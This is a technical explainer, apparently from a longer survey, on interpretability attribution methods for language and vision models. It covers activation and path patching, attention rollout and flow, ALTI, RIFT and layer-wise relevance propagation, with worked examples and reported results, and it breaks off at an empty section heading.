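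The effects in a causal tracing map can add up to far more than the total effect, because the same information passes through many layers on its way to the output and contributes to the map at each one. The map therefore doesn't divide the output among the tokens. Normalized effects aren't shares of a whole either. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) divides the denoising effect by the total effect to get a recovery score for each of seven regions of a prompt at each of 64 layers. The score can exceed 1, which the paper describes as amplification beyond the clean run. In the small network, restoring $h_1$ alone gives a recovery of 2.

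A map also doesn't show the contribution of tokens that the corruption leaves unchanged. In the Space Needle prompt, the words "is in downtown" are identical in both runs, so restoring their embeddings changes nothing. Yet without those words, nothing in the prompt would indicate that the next word should be a city.

### Choosing what to corrupt

Patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several comparisons for the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Changing the landmark to the Louvre traces how the model recalls the landmark's location. Translating the prompt into Italian traces how the model represents the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" traces how the model selects which property of the Colosseum to recall.

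*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses this kind of control in a counting task. It replaces the word "apple", the letter "a" or both in "The number of a's in apple is". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) similarly changes either the symbol or the content of the correct option in multiple-choice questions.

The choice of replacement can even separate two kinds of information about one token. In the IOI task, a group of attention heads that Wang and colleagues named S-Inhibition Heads steers the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. Their outputs could identify the name itself, "John", or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which one or both of these clues pointed the wrong way, patched in the heads' outputs from those prompts, and measured the logit difference:

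| Name clue | Position clue | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 3.55 |
| Inverted | Correct | 1.77 |
| Correct | Inverted | −0.99 |
| Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

The position clue affected the logit difference more than the name clue did. The
formula $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}}$ approximates the logit difference with an average error of 7% of the original difference. Each variable is 1 if its clue is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the name is random. A single score for the second "John" would merge the two clues.

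The corruption can be random noise or a similar word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two on factual recall using 145 pairs of matched prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". With noise, the MLP effects at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, but with word replacement the peak was hardly visible. Across the settings they tried, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the replacement peak. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper result.

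Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways beyond removing information. On clean IOI prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" preserved this pattern with the names' roles swapped. Adding noise to that token instead made the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' values recovered about half of the logit difference under noise and all of it under replacement. They call this evidence tentative, but it supports their advice to replace words rather than add noise whenever possible.

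The choice of which token to corrupt also affects the results. Experiments that corrupted the second "John" missed most of the three Name Mover Heads, while those that corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" found all three with almost every technique. For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda advise small changes to the prompt, which narrow down what each component responds to. To confirm a hypothesis about a circuit, they advise varying everything the circuit is supposed to respond to, corrupting all the components outside it and checking that the behavior persists.

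Noise has remained popular, although they wrote in 2024 that it had fallen out of common use. Choe and colleagues used it in 2025, and Kulumba and colleagues used it in 2026, averaging over five noise samples for each prompt. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies Meng and colleagues' procedure to a model that handles both speech and text. One attraction of noise is that it works on any prompt, while a replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original and a known answer of its own.

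Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) show in *Where Knowledge Collides* that a matching prompt can be hard to find. They trained models on contradictory biographies, such as ones giving the same person two different universities, to find where in the network the models selected one answer. Copying activations from a prompt about someone else with the right university also brings in every other difference between the two people. So they trained a second copy of each model without the contradictions and copied activations from that. At the best attention layer, the patch changed the answer in 21% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59–67% for three other models, close to the results from ordinary patching. For contradictions about real-world facts, the best rates were only 14–43%.

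### Choosing how to measure the output

Probability and logit difference can give different answers about the same patch. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of patching MLPs at the last subject token and divided the sum by the corresponding sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
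| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the researchers corrupted the input with noise and measured the output by logit difference, the last token of the subject was no longer the most important. Part of the evidence for the early site therefore depends on how they measured the output.

Softmax causes such differences. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Components add vectors to the residual stream, so their effects on logits are closer to additive. Probability also can't fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's replacement experiments on the IOI task, the corrupted run gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so a head that works against the right answer could lower it by at most 0.03. The experiments detected both known heads of this kind when they measured logit difference,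 but only one when they measured probability.

Logit difference can improve even when a patch only damages the model. A corrupted run usually favors the wrong answer, so the damage can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference the most, but they recommend checking the individual logits and computing several measures, since this takes little extra computation once the run is done.

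Some recent studies combine noise corruption with the logit-difference metric. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) does so for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks. It also uses one set of facts to choose which layers to test and another to measure their effects. This helps because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to shrink when the effect is measured again.

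### One layer or several

Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time because individual MLP blocks had negligible effects. Zhang and Nanda tested whether restoring several layers together has a larger effect than the sum of restoring each alone. At the peak, the joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

They offer two possible explanations. Restoring several layers may block corrupted information that would otherwise re-enter between them, or the layers may jointly do something that none of them can do alone. Either way, an effect found by restoring a window of layers is evidence about the whole window, and the layer at its center may not be special. They recommend trying single layers first.

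Researchers still often use wide windows when they want broad coverage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses matched prompts about Rome and Paris and patches every token position in blocks of eight layers for Llama and nine for Qwen. Such a search can show that a region matters, but not which layer within it.

### Patching one path

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the patched component. If patching head A changes the output, A may write to the output directly, or it may change what head B writes. To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which limits the change to chosen connections between a sender head and a receiver. It takes four passes:

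1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt with the sender at its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Let the MLPs and normalization recompute, and record what the receiver would compute.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more with the receiver set to that recorded value. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and measure the output.

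Freezing the other heads blocks every path from sender to receiver that passes through another head. A "direct" effect here can still pass through MLPs, because they are not frozen.

Wang and colleagues used this method to work backward from the answer in the IOI task. With the logits as the receiver, they found the three Name Mover Heads, in layers 9 and 10, and two later heads that worked against the correct name. They then made the Name Mover Heads' queries the receiver and found the four S-Inhibition Heads, which attend to the second "John". In further steps, they found heads that detect the repetition by attending from the second "John" to the first. Each step is a causal test, and the chain ends at particular tokens in the prompt. Every receiver requires a new set of runs, and someone has to decide which receiver to examine next.

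*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the method for stating and testing claims about where a behavior is located. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that the generalized version handles any number of paths and treats the network as an arbitrary computational graph.

### Blocking attention between positions

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so researchers can also trace that information by cutting attention connections. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call this attention knockout. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ at some layer, they set the attention score for that pair to $-\infty$ in every head before the softmax, which makes the attention weight $a_{rc}$ zero. The remaining weights still sum to 1, so the other positions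 receive more attention.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" blocked attention from the last position to either the subject tokens or the other tokens in the prompt. It did this in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J. Each model was tested on about 1,200 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the requested property before information about the subject.

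Geva and colleagues distinguish this method from causal tracing, which tests where information is located rather than where it moves. The method needs no corrupted prompt, and it can test words such as "is owned by" that adding noise to the subject leaves unchanged. However, it blocks access to a whole position, which may hold information about more than one word. If an earlier layer has already copied information about "Beats" to the position of "owned", blocking the subject's positions leaves that copy accessible, and blocking the position of "owned" blocks access to information about both words.

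## Backtracking along the strongest connections

Causal tracing takes at least one extra run of the model for each activation or connection tested, whereas backtracking can work from a single ordinary run. In its most literal form, backtracking starts at the output, picks out the connections that contributed most to it, and follows them back through the layers to the input.

### From a label back to the pixels

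Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *CNN Fixations*, did this for convolutional image classifiers. The early layers of such a network slide small filters over the picture and produce a stack of maps, called channels, each recording where one pattern occurs. In the last layers, every neuron receives input from every neuron below. The method runs the picture through the network once, stores the activations and starts from the neuron for the predicted label. What it does next depends on the kind of layer:

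- In a fully connected layer, it multiplies each activation below by the weight that connects it to the chosen neuron, and keeps every neuron whose product is positive.
- In a convolutional layer, it does the same multiplication within the patch that feeds the chosen neuron, adds up the products channel by channel, and keeps one location in the channel with the largest total.
- In a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest activation in each small patch, it keeps the location of that activation.
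- At a skip connection, it compares the two activations that meet there and follows the larger one.

The method repeats this for every neuron it has kept until it reaches the pixels. The result is a set of image locations, which Mopuri and colleagues call fixations.

They tested whether the fixations land on the right object. After discarding isolated fixations, they drew a box around the rest and compared it with the correct box on 50,000 images. With the VGG-16 network, the error rate was 55.2%, against 56.5% for a popular gradient-based method called Grad-CAM and 61.1% for plain gradients. This is decent evidence that the method finds objects, but weaker evidence that the network used those pixels. If a classifier recognized boats by the water around them, a perfect trace would mark the water and do badly on this test.

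Mopuri and colleagues also traced images with tiny adversarial changes that made the network give a wrong label. The fixations still marked the object, which the researchers count as robustness. But a trace that stays in the same place does little to explain why the label changed.

### What the hard choice discards

If three connections contribute 5, 0.01 and −4 to a neuron, the positive-product rule keeps the first two, treating them equally, and drops the third, even though the third lowers the neuron's total from about 5 to about 1. At a skip connection, the trace follows only the larger branch, even if that branch contributes just 51% of the sum.

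The small network with two sufficient inputs shows why the dropped terms matter. Its output is $h_1 - h_2$, so at the input $(1,1)$ the two products are 2 and −1. Backtracking keeps $h_1$ and drops $h_2$. Both inputs add 1 to $h_1$, so it keeps both and stops there, without assigning them amounts. Deleting $h_2$ leaves $y = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, which has the same trace. Setting either input to 0 lowers the output by 1 in this reduced network, but changes nothing in the original, where the dropped neuron $h_2$ offsets the change in $h_1$.

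Choosing one layer at a time can also miss the best route. Suppose the output takes 0.6 of its value from neuron $a$ and 0.4 from neuron $b$. The strongest connection into $a$ is 0.3, and the strongest into $b$ is 0.9. A method that always takes the strongest connection goes through $a$, and its route scores $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, although the route through $b$ scores $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. In *How you see me*, Gandikota and Mishra (2018) used a close variant of CNN Fixations and said that the Viterbi algorithm inspired it. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of hidden states behind a series of observations, and it avoids this mistake by scoring whole paths. Their method adopts its backward pass but still chooses one layer at a time.

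A softer approach keeps all the connections and divides the output score among them by a rule. Another shortcut, for transformers, is to use the attention weights, which already look like connection strengths between tokens.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

The trouble with attention weights is that, in the higher layers, they point to positions whose vectors already mix many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to follow them back to the input. Both treat the model as a graph with one node for each position at each layer. To allow for the residual stream, they average each layer's attention weights over its heads and mix the resulting matrix $A^l$ half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a position keeping its own vector:

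$$\hat{A}^l = \tfrac{1}{2}A^l + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together, $\hat{A}^L \cdots \hat{A}^1$. This gives the same result as multiplying the weights along each route from a token to the output and adding up the products.

For example, take three tokens and two layers with the same mixed weights in both. Row $i$ shows how much position $i$ takes from each position below:

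$$\hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The model predicts from position 3. Information from token 1 can reach that position by three routes. It can stay at position 1 and then move to position 3 ($1 \times 0.1$), pass through position 2 ($0.25 \times 0.3$), or move to position 3 first and then stay there ($0.1 \times 0.6$). Token 1's rollout score is the sum over these routes, $0.1 + 0.075 + 0.06 = 0.235$.

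Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between the token and the output. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and routes that share a pipe must split its capacity. In the example, the three routes from token 1 carry 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1, so the token's flow score is 0.45.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that they trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Then they compared each method's ranking of the tokens with the ranking by measured effect, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.29 for last-layer attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for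 flow. On a larger sentiment model, they compared the scores only with gradients, and neither rollout nor flow had a correlation above 0.14.

Their verb model also let every position attend to every other. In decoders, which generate text, positions can only attend backward, and they warned that this would bias both methods toward the first tokens. They suggested correcting for it.

### Replacing attention weights with contributions

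A large attention weight does little if the value vector it multiplies is close to zero. And a fixed half for the residual stream is a guess. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, address both problems with a method called ALTI. They write the output $y_i$ of an attention block as a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each position $j$, plus constant terms. Each vector includes the attention weights, the value and output matrices and the normalization, and the vector for position $i$ itself also includes the residual stream. A position gets more credit the closer its vector is to the total:

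$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of $c_{ij}$ across layers, as rollout does with attention weights.

On a BERT model that classifies movie reviews, deleting the tokens that ALTI ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.317 on average, compared with 0.074 for rollout and 0.223 for the best gradient method. Most of the gain seems to come from measuring closeness, since the drop was only 0.134 when Ferrando and colleagues scored each vector by its length instead.

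Like CNN Fixations, ALTI gives no credit to a vector that points against the total, but it can also give none to a vector that overshoots the total. In the output sum of the small network, $2 - 1 = 1$, the term 2 lies at distance 1 from the total and the term −1 at distance 2. Neither gets any credit, and the formula divides zero by zero. Long vectors are unlikely to cancel this much, but a component can still lose credit because another one partly cancels it.

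The scores also leave out the final step, which turns the last layer's vector into classes or words, so ALTI gives the same scores for every class. In the Mary and John prompt, such scores couldn't separate the reasons for "Mary" from the reasons against "John".

### Keeping only the important edges

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses ALTI's measure of closeness but returns to either keeping or discarding each edge. It starts at the final vector, from which the model predicts. At each step down, it computes the importance of every edge into the nodes it has kept and discards the edges below a threshold $\tau$. The edges include single attention heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream, so the resulting graph shows which heads a token passed through to reach the output.

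On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, these graphs consisted mostly of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. They also contained several heads that were active on nearly every prompt, such as ones that attend to the previous token. Ferrando and Voita removed these by subtracting the results for prompts with three different names. Their method took 5 seconds for 50 prompts, while an automated search by patching took 8 minutes.

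They argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the comparison prompt. In their example, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had used 1701 as the comparison. The routes showed the same heads at work on the 1701 prompt as on the 1732 prompt, presumably because the model still has to find a number above 01. With 1700 as the comparison, those heads became less important. This is a good argument against careless comparisons, but using the routes to separate task-specific heads from the rest also required a comparison prompt.

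The graph also depends on the threshold. If thirty edges into a node each have an importance of 0.03, they make up 90% of the total, but a threshold of 0.04 removes them all. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive version that lets users change the threshold and see the graph become denser or sparser. There is weaker evidence for attributing the output to a token that appears only at some thresholds than to one that appears at all of them.

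### The path of least resistance

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, score each token by its single best route through the whole network. They use the same mixed attention weights as rollout but treat them as electrical conductances. For layer $\ell$, with $\bar{A}^\ell$ the attention averaged over heads and $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, the conductance and resistance of the edge from position $j$ up to position $i$ are

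$$c_\ell(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{A}^\ell_{ij} + \delta_{ij}\big), \qquad r_\ell(i,j) = \frac{1}{c_\ell(i,j)}$$

Resistances along a route add up, as they do for resistors in series. A token's RIFT score is 1 divided by the lowest total resistance of any route from that token to the answer position $t$, the last token of the prompt.

There are far too many routes to check one by one, so RIFT uses a standard shortest-path algorithm:

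1. At the top layer $L$, give the answer position a cost of 0 and every other position an infinite cost.
2. For each position $j$ one layer down, look at every position $i \ge j$ that could have read from it. Add the resistance of that edge to the cost of $i$, and keep the smallest total:

$$B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j}\big[\,r_\ell(i,j) + B_\ell(i)\,\big]$$

3. Repeat down to the embeddings. The score of token $s$ is $1/B_0(s)$.

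The result is exact, because any route from $j$ consists of one edge followed by a route from some $i$, and the algorithm has already found the best route from each $i$. One sweep scores every token and takes about $LT^2$ operations for $T$ tokens.

In the three-token example, token 1's easiest route goes through position 2 and has a resistance of $1/0.25 + 1/0.3 \approx 7.33$. The three methods disagree about which token comes first:

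| Token | Rollout | Flow | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.45 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.60 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.360 | 0.60 | 0.300 |

Because resistances are added along a path, a single weak link greatly increases the total. Staying at the same position adds between 1 and 2 per layer. Moving to another position adds 2 divided by the attention weight, which is 4 for a weight of 0.5 and 200 for a weight of 0.01. In a 28-layer model, a token that the answer position attends to directly with a weight of 0.5 has a total resistance of at most 58. If the strongest such weight is 0.01, a direct route has a resistance of at least 227.

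### Why adding up routes favors early tokens

A route through a decoder can stay at a position or move forward, but it can't move back. The number of routes from token $s$ to the answer position $t$ through $L$ layers is

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

In a 28-layer network, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes to it, since the one step forward can happen at any layer. A token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$ routes, since its 100 steps can be spread over the layers in many ways.

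Jin and colleagues prove how this affects the scores when every edge has the same conductance $c$. RIFT gives every token $c/L$. Attention flow gives $c(t-s+1)$, which grows linearly with distance. Rollout gives $c^L N(s,t)$, so a token 100 positions back would score about $10^{26}$ times as high as the token one position back. They prove a similar result for effective resistance, the measure they first expected to work, in which current spreads over all the routes at once.

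Real attention weights aren't equal. Each position's weights sum to 1, so a position that attends to more tokens places less weight on each, on average. The bias toward the start remains, however. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that masking out later tokens biases deep attention networks toward earlier positions. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) derive a limit on how sensitive the final vector can be to each input token. This limit is a sum over weighted routes, and early tokens have more routes.

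Some of this bias is real. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured gradients at each position and averaged them over many texts. Tokens near the beginning and end often had more influence than those in the middle. Rollout with the residual stream's share fixed at one half did not reproduce this pattern, and the average distance between its profile and the measured one was 0.60. When they estimated the share separately for each layer, the distance fell to 0.09. So a better-weighted rollout can describe how influence varies with position on average. Identifying which token mattered in a single prompt is a different task, because the important word could be anywhere.

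### Testing RIFT by replacing tokens

Jin and colleagues tested the scores on 576 held-out prompts, using three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, all with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Most prompts were artificial lookup tasks, with records such as "river: M" scattered among filler text. The other 128 were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that had one-word answers. The researchers fixed the code and the rule for success before measuring any effects on these prompts.

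In each prompt they chose 12 tokens and replaced each one twice, with two random tokens of the same kind. A key word became another key word, for instance. The measured effect was the average size of the change in a logit difference or, for the Wikipedia questions, in the log-probability of the answer. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the scores and these effects within each prompt:

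| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Follow two linked records | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Recall the first of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Across the nine combinations of model and prompt type, RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, which was 0.23 to 0.50 higher than rollout's and 0.44 to 0.65 higher than attention flow's. On 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest.

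A correlation of 0.6 is more impressive given how noisy the measurements are. The effects of two different replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, and RIFT predicted the effect of a single replacement 77–96% as well as the other replacement did. RIFT scored a whole prompt in a few milliseconds, while replacing every token of a Wikipedia prompt took 4 to 11 seconds.

Much of this success comes from telling the relevant record apart from everything else. On the artificial tasks, a score that only marked which tokens belonged to the relevant records would have reached 0.65 to 0.70, beating RIFT. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was 0.19 to 0.33. The Wikipedia results are more impressive because RIFT beat a score that marked the answer and the nearby words from the question, and still reached 0.44 and 0.42 on the other words.

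For the token holding the answer, the best route went directly to the answer position in 94–100% of prompts. The largest single attention weight from the answer position to a token was therefore a strong baseline, scoring 0.03 to 0.20 below RIFT. Harder tasks, in which information passes through several positions, would better test whether finding whole routes is worthwhile. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, and the tests used rollout and flow without the position correction that Abnar and Zuidema suggested.

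RIFT doesn't use the answer, so it gives an input token the same score for every possible next word. Its scores are also always positive, so they can't show the direction of an effect. When Jin and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted direction as well as size, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.47, though the standard baselines did worse.

### Fixed attention weights are not interventions

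All of these attention-based methods take the weights from one run and hold them fixed. Ferrando and Voita describe them as "prediction-specific constants", and Barbero and colleagues assume in their proof that the weights don't depend on the input. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" to mean influence within the rollout calculation, not the actual evolution of the model's hidden states.

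A real intervention changes the attention weights. In the Mary and John prompt, for instance, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the Name Mover Heads attend to "John". If their weights were frozen, they would keep copying "Mary". A calculation on the original weights can show that some head attended to the second "John", but not that changing the word would redirect other heads.

RIFT's agreement with the replacement tests is therefore an empirical result about certain models and prompts, and the method doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that RIFT works because content travels through a few strong routes, while the many weak ones mostly add noise from position. In both 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, their best routes on the artificial tasks mostly jumped to the answer position at layer 20 of 28. They haven't checked this by intervening on the model,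 but patching the answer position around that layer would test it directly.

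## Passing a score backward layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score to be explained, such as the logit of "Mary", unlike rollout, attention flow and RIFT. It divides that score among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons one layer further down, and so on to the input. Each share is called a relevance. A negative relevance means that the neuron or input counted against the output under the rule used to divide the score.

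*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied it to words. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers, but scored only attention heads and did not propagate relevance back to the input tokens.

### Dividing one neuron's relevance

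A neuron $j$ adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$. The basic rule gives each input the same fraction of the neuron's relevance $R_j$ as it supplied of $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

An input that contributed 3 of a neuron's total of 4 gets three quarters of that neuron's relevance. Activation functions such as ReLU pass relevance on unchanged. Without biases, the total relevance is the same at every layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the output score. This property, called conservation, is the main appeal of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

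The fractions get out of hand when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.99 add up to 0.01, so a relevance of 1 turns into 500 for one input and −499 for the other. The stabilized rule adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two shares shrink to about 45.5 and −45.4. They add up to 0.09, so the stabilizer absorbs the other 0.91.

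Biases absorb relevance too. A bias supplies part of $z_j$ but has no inputs to pass relevance to, so its share $(b_j/z_j)R_j$ stops there. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the tokens' relevances add up to the logit only if all the model's biases are zero.

At a linear layer, the basic LRP rule provably gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. In a ReLU network, basic LRP is therefore equivalent to gradient times input. It takes little compute because it needs only one backward pass, but its scores depend on how the output responds to tiny changes in the input.

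### Conservation in the small network

The small network with two sufficient inputs, $y = h_1 - h_2$, shows how little conservation settles. At the input $(1,1)$, $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and $y = 1$. The basic rule works as follows:

1. The output has a relevance of 1. The terms 2 and −1 supplied it, so $h_1$ gets 2 and $h_2$ gets −1.
2. Each input supplied half of $h_1$, so each gets 1 from it.
3. The sum inside $h_2$ is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Each input supplied 1 and the bias supplied −1. Multiplying by the relevance of −1 gives each input −1 and the bias +1.

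Each input ends up with $1 - 1 = 0$, and the bias of −1 inside $h_2$ gets all the credit for the output.

Assigning part of the score to the bias doesn't show which input was responsible. One fix is to divide the bias's share equally between the inputs. Another is to follow only positive contributions, which ignores $h_2$.

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
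| Basic rule, bias shared equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Positive contributions only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

All three rules conserve the total, as would a rule that gave 0.9 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$. The basic rule's scores happen to match each input's noising effect of 0, but a score of 0.5 matches neither the noising effect nor the denoising effect of 1.

### What breaks in a transformer

Conservation is hard to maintain in a transformer. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that existing attribution methods can violate it badly, for reasons that are easy to see with gradient times input.

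Attention multiplies activations by each other. For a product $ab$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, so gradient times input assigns $ab$ to each factor, and the two scores add up to twice the product. This happens when attention multiplies queries by keys, and again when it multiplies attention weights by values.

Normalization has nearly the opposite problem, because it loses nearly all the total relevance that arrives at the layer. Doubling a vector also doubles its root mean square, so RMSNorm's output stays the same. Since scaling all the entries together has no effect, their gradient-times-input shares add up to zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

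Softmax produces positive attention weights even when every attention score is zero. It therefore acts partly like a bias, adding output that no input accounts for.

Researchers usually fix the problem with normalization by treating the divisor as a constant, which makes the layer linear. They agree less on how to handle attention. *XAI for Transformers* proposes conservative propagation (CP-LRP), which also holds the attention weights constant. The output of a head is then a weighted sum of values, and the basic rule assigns all of the head's relevance to those values. In code, this only requires detaching the weights, so that the backward pass treats them as constants.

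A drawback of CP-LRP is that it assigns no relevance to queries and keys. In the Mary and John prompt, it can therefore assign relevance to "Mary" for being copied, but not to the second "John" for redirecting attention.

### Sending relevance through attention

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, does send relevance through the attention weights. At a product, it gives half the relevance to each factor. If $A$ holds the attention weights, $V$ the values and $O = AV$ the head's output, then the weight from position $j$ to position $i$ gets

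$$R_{A_{ji}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\, R_{O_{jp}}$$

The other half goes to the values by the same fractions. To get from the attention weights to the scores $Z$ that entered the softmax, AttnLRP uses gradient times input:

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_k R_{A_{jk}}\Big)$$

It then splits the relevance of each $Z_{ji}$ equally between the query and the key.

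The softmax step does not conserve relevance. Suppose a position attends to two tokens with equal weights of 0.5, and those weights have relevances of 0.3 and 0.1. If both attention scores are 0, both get a relevance of 0, and the total of 0.4 is lost. Arras and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that softmax has something like a built-in bias. But adding the same number to every score also changes the relevance, even though it has no effect on what the head does. If both scores are 10 instead of 0, the attention weights are still 0.5 each, but the formula gives relevances of 1 and −1.

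Researchers use the AttnLRP rules for more than heatmaps. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for example, uses them to reduce hallucinations in models that combine text with other kinds of input.

### Relevance for positions

A transformer's output also depends on where each token stands. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods ignored this. In GPT-2, the first layer receives the sum of a word vector $E_i$ and a position vector $P_i$, so the position should get its own share:

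$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(P_i + E_i)$$

If an entry of the sum contains 3 from the word and 1 from the position, a quarter of its relevance belongs to the position. Counting only the word's share leaves out that quarter, so the total relevance is not conserved.

Llama and many other models use rotary encodings instead of adding a position vector. At every layer, these encodings rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Bakish and colleagues treat each rotation as an extra input and give it half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. A token's final score is its word's relevance plus its position's relevance summed over all layers.

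On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, this raised the score from AttnLRP's 0.365 to 0.377, where higher is better. The position shares alone scored 0.374. The gain was smaller for ordinary next-word prediction, from 0.559 to 0.562.

Using the combined score to attribute an output to words has two problems. The score includes relevance that belongs to a token's position, but replacing "Mary" with "Tom" leaves the position unchanged, so that relevance isn't part of the replacement's effect. The final sum also keeps only positive terms, so the scores can't show that a token counted against the output, and they would no longer add up to the output even if every earlier step conserved relevance.

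### Rules for every operation

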